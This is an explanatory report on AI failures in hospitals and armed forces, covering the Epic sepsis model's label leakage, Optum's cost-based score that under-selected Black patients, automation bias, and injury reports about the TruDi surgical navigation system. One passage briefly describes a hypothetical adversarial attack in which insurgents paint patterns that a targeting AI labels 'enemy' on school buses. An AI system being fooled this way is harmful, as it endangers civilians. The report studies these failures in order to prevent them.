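# Unforeseen failures of AI in medicine and war, and how to anticipate them

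## What counts as an unforeseen failure, and why medicine and war are hard cases

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help doctors decide which patients need attention and help armed forces decide what to strike. Some have failed in ways their users did not expect, and in both fields a failure can kill people before anyone notices it. In this report, an unforeseen failure is one that surprised the people who relied on the system, even if it did not surprise everyone.

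Organisations that run dangerous technology learn mostly from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators look for the cause, and the airline or the regulator changes a procedure. This works less well the rarer the accidents are. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, wrote that sometimes "history is not generous with experience". Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explained that a handful of accidents gives investigators very little data, and that within a single accident they may be unable to tell a contributing cause from a coincidence. A dispute over liability can then keep them from learning what they otherwise might have. Trial and error, the usual way to improve, does too much harm when each error is a disaster. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) described a further irony in commercial aviation, which is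 that the better an industry gets at preventing accidents, the less it has to learn from. The worst accident may also be the first of its kind, with no earlier one to study.

### Three ways of not seeing it coming

Risk analysts sometimes call a surprising event with extreme consequences a "black swan". Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, sorted such events by who knew what beforehand, and Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide for the offshore industry, uses the same scheme. In plain words:

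- Nobody imagined it. Until about 1960 engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, because the experiments behind that belief had used too little gas.
- Somebody knew, but the warning did not reach the people deciding. The managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 did not know that the contractor's engineers still opposed the launch, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found.
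- The people deciding considered it and dismissed it. An analysis for the power company TEPCO in 2008 raised the possibility of a 10-metre tsunami at its Fukushima plants, and TEPCO later defended its inaction by saying that the analysis lacked a reasonable wave model, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*.

A real accident can fit more than one category. Challenger also belongs under "considered and dismissed", since the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA and its contractor had known of trouble with the rocket joint for years and had come to treat it as an acceptable risk. A failure that surprises one person may also be familiar to a colleague. The Norwegian guide describes a gas leak on an offshore platform that began with corroded valve bolts. Staff had seen the valve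 sweating and had judged in a risk assessment that the repair could wait. Specialists elsewhere in the company knew this type of corrosion well, and it had already broken bolts on the same platform, but the assessment used none of this knowledge.

Whether a failure counts as unforeseen also depends on how broadly one looks. A blowout somewhere in the oil industry over the next ten years would surprise nobody, but a blowout on a particular platform nearly always surprises its crew. Similarly, anyone can predict that some hospital's AI software will fail this year, but that prediction is almost useless to the hospital where it happens.

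Haugen and Vinnem (2015) object to the whole scheme. They would keep the term "black swan" for events that nobody knew about, and they think the wider usage leads to bad risk management. They have a point, because a manager who ignored a memo should not get to call the result unforeseeable. But this is mainly a disagreement about terminology. The cases are worth separating because, as Aven argued, they call for different remedies. A lost warning points to a fault in how information travels through an organisation. If people dismissed the danger, investigators need to examine how they judged its probability and on what evidence. Events that nobody has imagined are much harder to prepare for, and the best available defence may be a system that can absorb a shock of any kind. Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was, because after an accident investigators know which of the many signals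 mattered.

### How AI systems go wrong

That scheme describes what people knew, so we also need one that describes what the machine did. The most convenient is in *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The brief's examples are invented, though real incidents inspired most of them.

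In a robustness failure, a system works in ordinary conditions but breaks down in unusual or hostile ones. Machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from example data instead of following a programmer's rules, are especially prone to this when the world differs from the examples. Arnold and Toner imagine a phone app that spots early skin cancer. The developers train and test it mainly on data from northern Europe. It does very well, and millions of Americans download it. A few years later, public health researchers notice a rise in late-stage cancers among Black patients, because the app is much less accurate on dark skin. In a military version, insurgents steal the code of a targeting system, work out which painted patterns it will label "enemy", and paint them on the roofs of school buses.

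In a specification failure, the system does what its designers built it to do, but that turns out to be the wrong thing. In the brief's example, a navigation app built to find the roads with the least traffic sends drivers down side roads during a wildfire. Those roads are empty because the authorities have evacuated the area. The app's designers had not accounted for fire.

An assurance failure occurs when people cannot check or correct a system well enough while it is running. Engineers can test a simple machine exhaustively, but a modern AI system has too many possible inputs for that. Its owners usually check a sample of its decisions, which shows how it behaves on average but reveals little about extreme cases. Arnold and Toner's example is ambulance-routing software that suddenly starts sending patients from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but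 do nothing, because the software's odd choices have always turned out well.

A failure's category in one scheme doesn't determine its category in the other. The skin cancer app's failure is a robustness failure, for example, but whether anyone could have foreseen it depends on whether a dermatologist had asked whose skin was in the training data. One system can also fail in several of these ways at once.

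### From a score to an alarm

Much of the AI in hospitals is predictive, meaning that it classifies patients or gives each one a risk score. The software uses data such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results to calculate the score, say a number between 0 and 1, which represents the chance of some bad event. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the software raises an alarm whenever a score reaches it. Each patient then falls into one of four groups.

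| | Patient has the condition | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| No alarm | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Three ratios describe how good the alarm is:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real cases that the system detects.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy patients whom it leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.

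Lowering the threshold catches more real cases, which raises sensitivity, but it also flags more healthy people, which lowers specificity. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores separate sick and healthy people perfectly. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgement about which error is worse, and the software cannot make that judgement from the data alone.

Positive predictive value has a further property that catches people out: it depends on how common the condition is. If *p* is the share of patients who have it, then

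positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, healthy patients so outnumber sick ones that a system with fairly high sensitivity and specificity can still raise more false alarms than true ones. The formula applies to any system that sorts rare threats from common harmless things, including an air-defence radar when most of the aircraft in range are friendly.

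### The person who is supposed to check

Most systems of this kind are decision-support software, which ranks, summarises or recommends while a person makes the formal decision, such as a doctor ordering treatment or an officer approving a strike. In principle this is a strong safeguard, because a machine's error does no harm until a person accepts it.

People often accept a machine's output without the check they would otherwise make, a tendency called automation bias. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved "without independent scrutiny", according to a later study, and the pilot died. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, whom the article quotes, blames how such jobs are designed.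 Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then leave a person to monitor the machine for mistakes, which people do very poorly.

If a system is right 99 times in 100, a busy user who always agrees with it will usually do better than one who second-guesses it. But systems go wrong most often in unusual conditions, and by then the user has stopped checking after a long run of ordinary successes. So a human check can be weakest in the cases the organisation added it to catch.

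### The same mistake in 500 hospitals

A fair comparison of AI with doctors has to count doctors' mistakes too. But a widely used model's errors spread differently from one doctor's.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a doctor has a 1% chance of holding a particular dangerous false belief about how an infection looks in old people. If 500 hospitals each have one such doctor in charge, and the doctors' errors are independent, then on average five hospitals will treat these patients wrongly. The chance that at least one does is above 99%, and the chance that all 500 do is practically zero. If all 500 hospitals instead rely on a single model that has a 1% chance of containing the same error, the average is still five hospitals, but there is a 99% chance that none of them goes wrong and a 1% chance that all 500 do.

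Engineers call the second pattern a common-cause failure, in which one fault produces errors in many places at once. The average harm is identical in the two cases, so comparing average error rates would not reveal the difference. When hospitals make mistakes independently, a mistake almost certainly shows up somewhere while hundreds of other hospitals get it right, and the profession can learn from the contrast. With a shared mistake, there is no small early accident to learn from, and a second opinion from another hospital does not help if that hospital runs the same software.

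The contrast is less stark in practice, because doctors read the same textbooks and can share the same errors, and hospitals may set different thresholds for the same model. A shared model also has one advantage. Once somebody has found a fault, its maker can correct every copy in a single update. Still, the concentration is real. Most US hospitals with predictive AI use models from the company that supplies their electronic health records, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR-integrated predictive AI spikes*.

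### Hospitals and armed forces in late 2026

AI is already routine in American medicine. In 2024, about 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their health records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology. Most of these hospitals had checked models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had checked all or most of the models they used. Also in 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI, which writes text, in their records systems, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI.

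Individual clinicians have also adopted AI quickly. Over 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) said they used AI at work, double the share in 2023. Daily use among nurses has doubled to 32% (Twenter, 2026, *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles*). The physicians mostly used AI for documentation and summaries, and the nurses for patient education, communication and administration. A mistake in a summary can still affect a patient, but less directly than a missed alarm.

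Military figures are harder to interpret. The Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, had more than 2 million users in one week of September 2026, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. It has about half a million heavy users, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*. Yet ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* gave a total of 1.7 million separate people, out of more than 3 million personnel, nine months after the launch. Either use jumped late or the counts measure different things. The department describes the portal's newest tools as aids for planning, logistics and administration, so the totals are little guide to the use of AI in targeting. For targeting, commands across the US forces now use the Maven Smart System, which combines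 sensor and intelligence feeds so that users can identify targets, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, an article on the Pentagon's AI chief.

Medicine and war both put AI into decisions about life and death, but they differ in ways that affect how people find failures. The plainest difference is that an enemy in war will study the software and hide from it, feed it false signals or try to break into it, which a tumour cannot do. Even without deliberate deception, a battlefield varies more than any sample of data collected beforehand. CSET notes in a separate brief on military decisions that commanders want AI because it reduces their uncertainty about the enemy, but relying on it adds uncertainty about whether the AI itself is working or whether someone has compromised it.

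Medicine and war also differ in secrecy. Hospitals record what happened to each patient, and an outside researcher who gets access can compare the alarms with the outcomes and publish the result, although commercial confidentiality and patient privacy hinder this, sometimes badly. Armed forces classify the systems, the data and often the investigations, so an outsider may not even learn that software played a part in a strike.

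Medicine is in some respects the harder case because its errors can take longer to come to light. When a missile hits a friendly aircraft or a school, people know within hours that something went wrong, even if the cause takes months to establish or never becomes public. Preventable errors in health care kill far more people than air crashes do, as Tamuz noted, but the deaths happen one patient at a time and usually without publicity. When a prediction tool misses a dangerous illness, the patients were already sick and might have got worse anyway, so someone has to collect and count the cases to see the fault.

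## Two hospital prediction tools whose faults went unnoticed

Researchers have done that counting for two tools that American hospitals were already using widely. One is a sepsis alarm, which missed two-thirds of cases when University of Michigan researchers tested it. The other is a score for choosing patients who need extra help, which passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected.

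### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, but the early symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases. Software that monitors every patient's record around the clock is therefore appealing.

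Epic Systems, whose records software more than half of US hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that adds up weighted items from a patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

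Hundreds of hospitals already had the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which they described as the first independent test. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The software had calculated scores during each stay, so the researchers could compare them with what happened to the patient. They ignored scores from after the onset of sepsis and counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, Michigan's threshold.

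Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model failed to flag 1,709 of these. It produced alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations in all. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The three ratios follow:

- Sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%
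- Specificity = 29,775 / 35,903 = 83%
- Positive predictive value = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The alarm missed two in three sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The 843 correct alerts overstate its value, because doctors had already given all but 183 of those patients timely antibiotics. If those 183 are the patients the alarm could have helped, staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

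Researchers also want a measure that covers every possible threshold, not only 6. The usual one is the area under the curve (AUC). To calculate it, they plot the sensitivity at each threshold against the share of patients without sepsis who set off a false alarm, join the points, and measure the area beneath the line. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

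Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63, which means the model ranked the two patients in the wrong order in about 37 of every 100 such pairs. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

### Why Epic's figures looked better

This is partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Departments and hospitals bill differently, however, and billing codes are a poor guide to who was ill. Epic also set the start of each case at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

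Epic had therefore trained its model to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. If every doctor overlooked a case, the training data would not record it as sepsis, even though an alarm would be most useful in such cases. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, and Epic's figures may well have been right under its own definition. But a hospital buying an early warning system needed to know how well the model detected sepsis that doctors had not yet recognised.

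The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Such an order is a strong sign of sepsis because it means a doctor already suspects an infection. An alert that follows the order will often be correct, but it comes too late for the doctor to learn anything from it.

Epic disputed the study, calling the researchers' set-up hypothetical in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more cases, while a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms. It said that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

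Epic's argument about the threshold is weak. Six is within the range Epic recommended, and a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but could not have caught more than 33% of the cases. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic's point about the 183 patients is better, since a hospital might reasonably accept 38 assessments to catch one neglected case of a disease this deadly. But that assumes staff keep responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. STAT reported that doctors stopped paying attention to the alerts and some hospitals turned them off.

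Epic also rejected the description of its model as a company secret, saying in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. The correction is fair, but a hospital cannot tell from the formula how well the model will work on its own patients.

### Alerts that follow the doctor

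The 2021 study counted predictions made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors often act earlier than that. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors acted. The researchers used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then scored the same model three times.

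| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of a doctor's suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance in the bottom row, which is the one that matters for an early warning, even though the top row looks good. About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so a doctor who picked patients at random would have been right about as often as the alarm.

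Specialists call this problem label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the data the model uses to predict it. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, suspects that the records reflect clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

Leakage does not explain the whole fall. The record contains less information early in a stay, so any model would predict less accurately then. Kamran and colleagues estimated this effect with a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, which shows that the task was hard to begin with. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which fits the leakage explanation. These results all come from a single medical centre.

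Other hospitals got different results. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis to catch, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once, perhaps because very sick people resemble people with sepsis. In two Houston emergency departments, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that 31% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, compared with 12% in Michigan, but the model still missed 59% of the Houston cases. The Houston team defined sepsis differently, which may explain some of the difference.

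These studies measured how well the model's scores matched patients' diagnoses, so they don't show whether anyone died because staff relied on it.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on the model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the model relies less on antibiotic orders than the old one, and Epic now recommends that each hospital train it on its own patients' data before use.

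Epic also replaced its old definition of sepsis with an international one, Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. The company said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. That may be true, but the definition came out in 2016, two years before the model's release.

This version did much better in two large tests from 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead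 of the doctors.

Most of the model's alarms were still false. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Even a much better model can have a low positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, when few patients have the condition. At MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, the specificity was 96%, but only 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients, 180 would have sepsis and the alarm would catch 108 of them. It would also flag 4% of the other 9,820, or about 393, so roughly one alarm in five would be correct.

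The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could catch a very different share of cases. The model is also unreliable in the first hour for patients without a blood count, so the researchers left out sepsis cases that began in that hour in those patients. These made up between 10% and 30% of all cases, depending on the site.

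The test also had a weakness, because doctors could see the new model's alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to help decide who had sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates did not change when the sites switched models, which suggests that the effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They tested the new model on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, using three standard definitions of sepsis. There were 5,832 cases under the first definition, Sepsis-3, and 3,881 and 2,366 under the other two. The AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. Under Sepsis-3, excluding predictions made after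 orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not reduce the AUC, but excluding those made after the first lactate test reduced it to 0.75. The new model may therefore still rely partly on doctors' suspicions, though far less than the old one did.

A third test was less encouraging. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new model at a three-hospital system near Boston without training it locally. They first judged it in the usual way, by each patient's highest score, and got an AUC of 0.86. But nurses have to decide about each alert as it arrives, before they can know a patient's highest score for the whole stay. When the researchers checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often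 mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, and a simulated eight-hour mute lowered the AUC further, to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

No one knows whether either version saves lives. A before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% once alerts began. Dutta and colleagues doubt this result because the study identified patients through billing codes. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

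### A score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra attention to patients with complicated illnesses. To choose patients, they use commercial software that assigns each one a risk score. With one widely used tool, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors decided whether to admit those between the 55th and 96th, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

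Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined this tool using data from a large health system. Unusually, the data included both the insurance claims used to calculate the score and the patients' medical records, so the researchers could check how ill patients with the same score were. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*.

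At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure, and worse results on tests for anaemia and cholesterol. These measurements are useful because the count of illnesses includes only those that have been diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, their records probably leave out more of their illnesses, and the true gap could be wider than the recorded one.

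The software predicted each patient's future health care costs, as its makers intended. It was about equally accurate for both races, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost similar amounts. But US health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients are less likely to receive treatment. Healthcare Dive put the difference at $1,801 a year on average. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

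Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. To estimate what the share would be without the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients rose to 46.5%. The study did not follow patients to see how being left out affected their health.

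Without using a more sophisticated algorithm or more data, the researchers then changed the software to predict a combination of a patient's future cost and number of chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 84%, as measured by the excess illness of Black patients at equal scores.

The study did not name the tool, but Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, made it. Optum ran the same analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own records and confirmed the result, counting 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. Optum worked with the researchers on the correction. It also called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. New York's regulators asked the company to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. UnitedHealth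 welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

UnitedHealth's statement was true, and predicting cost can be reasonable. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, and a health system that ran the programme purely to save money might want this score. The disagreement is about the programme's purpose. If it exists to help the patients with the greatest medical need, the accuracy of the cost prediction is irrelevant. The number of chronic conditions reflects need much better than cost does, though it is also an imperfect target because extra attention does not always help the sickest patients most.

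### Checks that would have exposed them

The cost score was a clear specification failure: it predicted costs fairly well, but costs were the wrong thing to predict. The sepsis model generally predicted badly, for two kinds of reason. Its results varied from hospital to hospital, which is a lack of robustness, and Epic had also given it a poor target. Both companies had trained their software on records of what the health system did, such as orders and bills, and used these as a stand-in for how ill people were.

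The two faults call for different checks. For the sepsis model, a hospital needed a local validation, meaning a test on its own patients before staff rely on the tool. Mass General Brigham's silent trial of the second version is a good example of how to do one:

1. The hospitals trained the model on about 250,000 of their own encounters from early 2023.
2. From March to August 2024 it scored new patients every 15 minutes, and nobody treating them saw the scores.
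3. The researchers compared the scores with what happened, under each definition of sepsis, and repeated the comparison with only the predictions that came before a doctor's orders.
4. For a range of thresholds they worked out how many cases the alarm would catch, how much warning it would give and how many patients staff would have to assess for each real case.
5. They looked for differences between groups of patients and types of hospital, and for any decline from week to week.

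Michigan could have learned most of what it published in 2021 by running the tool silently for a few months before switching the alerts on. But a silent test can't show how nurses will respond to live alerts when they are tired, and its results may not hold at another hospital or after the patients change. Before anyone had data to test, a step-by-step hazard analysis could have raised one of the problems, which was that an alarm could sound after the doctor had already acted.

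The cost score would have easily passed the same kind of trial if the hospital had compared predicted costs with actual costs, and more data would only have made the pass more convincing. Finding the fault required comparing the score with a different measure, such as illness, separately for Black and white patients. Optum already had the records it needed to do this, but nobody had thought to make the comparison until the researchers did. Optum reproduced the result once they brought it to the company.

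People outside both companies were the first to question the tools, for fairly ordinary reasons. The makers had tested their products against their own targets, and the products met them. A doctor can dismiss a false sepsis alert in seconds and forget it, and a failure to offer a patient extra care is not recorded anywhere as a mistake. Hospitals had the records needed to find the pattern of errors, but Wong and colleagues (2026) note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them. Validation requires people who can do the analysis. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work, much as they already support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. The academics had access to both the scores and the medical records, and they were free to publish what they found.

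In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study was published, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, while 731 hospitals had the new version, according to Epic's figures. Some of those still using the original may have good reason, since it reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four health systems in the 2026 comparison. But a hospital cannot know whether the model performs that well on its own patients without testing it on them.

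## Surgical navigation with AI added, and what injury reports can show

The researchers who tested the sepsis alarm had the records of every patient, including those for whom nothing went wrong. Outsiders seldom get such data for a surgical device, so they usually have to judge whether AI has made an operation more dangerous from reports of malfunctions and injuries.

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described a steep rise in injury reports about TruDi to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after the company selling the system added AI to it.

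### What the AI added

Before sinus surgery a patient has a CT scan, which gives a three-dimensional picture of the head. TruDi, on sale since 2018, marks the tip of the surgeon's instrument on that picture. Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA clearance documents, has the 2023 description of how it works:

1. The surgeon uses a probe to match the patient's face to the scan.
2. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The software calculates the tip's position from that current.
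3. A tracker on the patient's forehead corrects for movements of the head.
4. The screen shows the tip on the scan and updates it ten times a second.

The specification allows a typical error of 2 millimetres. Larger errors can be dangerous because the sinuses lie close to the brain, the optic nerves and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the head.

None of this involves machine learning. In September 2021 Acclarent, then the Johnson & Johnson company selling TruDi, added two AI features, which it announced as "a leap forward" (Acclarent, 2021). TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so that the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument gets close to one. TruPath calculates the shortest route to a target without crossing bone. Magnetic tracking still locates the instrument on the scan.

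### The reports and the lawsuits

In the roughly three years before AI was added to TruDi, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after TruDi showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one patient, fluid from around the brain leaked through the nose. A surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. The longer second period explains little of the increase, since reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 24.

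The same surgeon, Marc Dean, operated on both stroke patients, Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023, and both have sued. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company of unresolved problems, and that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. If these claims are true, the company's decision-makers had considered the danger and dismissed it. But Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material secret. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what the company was measuring.

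Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the injuries. It told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. Integra has an interest in this reading, and it was still promoting TruDi at a surgeons' conference in October 2026 (Integra LifeSciences, 2026). But the FDA similarly warns that its reports often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own.

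The courts have not settled the question either. In June 2024, a Texas appeals court stopped Ralph from questioning Acclarent under oath before suing it. Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, wrote that Ralph had not shown why she needed to. According to the opinion, Ralph wanted to find out whether her injury came from negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nervous system, or a defect in the device. Her lawyer said that the monitoring had apparently worked properly, and that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". That could be because the screen misled him or because he lost his bearings for some other reason.

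On 21 September 2026, another Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent over the disclosure of redacted parts of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The documents may eventually help establish what the company knew, but the court made no finding of fault.

### Wrong positions have ordinary causes too

In March 2019, before TruDi had any AI, Acclarent recalled 14 suction instruments because calibration faults made the system display the tip's orientation incorrectly, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), a copy of FDA data. In November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch, the company recalled another 1,543 for bad calibration. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery among the possible consequences. Judging by their lot numbers,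 many of these instruments were made in 2019 and 2020. Surgeons may therefore have been using badly calibrated instruments before and after the AI was added, and a position error reported in late 2021 could easily have come from one of them.

Later recalls suggest the same thing. In July 2024, Integra recalled 265 more suction instruments, according to RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024). In October 2025, it recalled an adapter that could make the system miss its accuracy specification, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026* (2025).

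The most interesting recall, from September 2023, involved a version of the software that showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place on the screen. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. The software fault arose after 2021, so it is closer to what the lawsuits allege, but it could have been an ordinary programming mistake.

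None of this rules out the AI as a cause. If TruSeg drew the edge of a structure in the wrong place, a surgeon might well say the system showed the wrong location, even though the tracking was accurate. Surgeons who get used to proximity warnings may also take the absence of a warning to mean that they are safe, which would be a form of automation bias. And adding any large feature to a program can break something else in it. Ralph's lawyer reasonably asked whether anyone had checked that the software was not "making predictive guesses about the anatomy of the sinuses".

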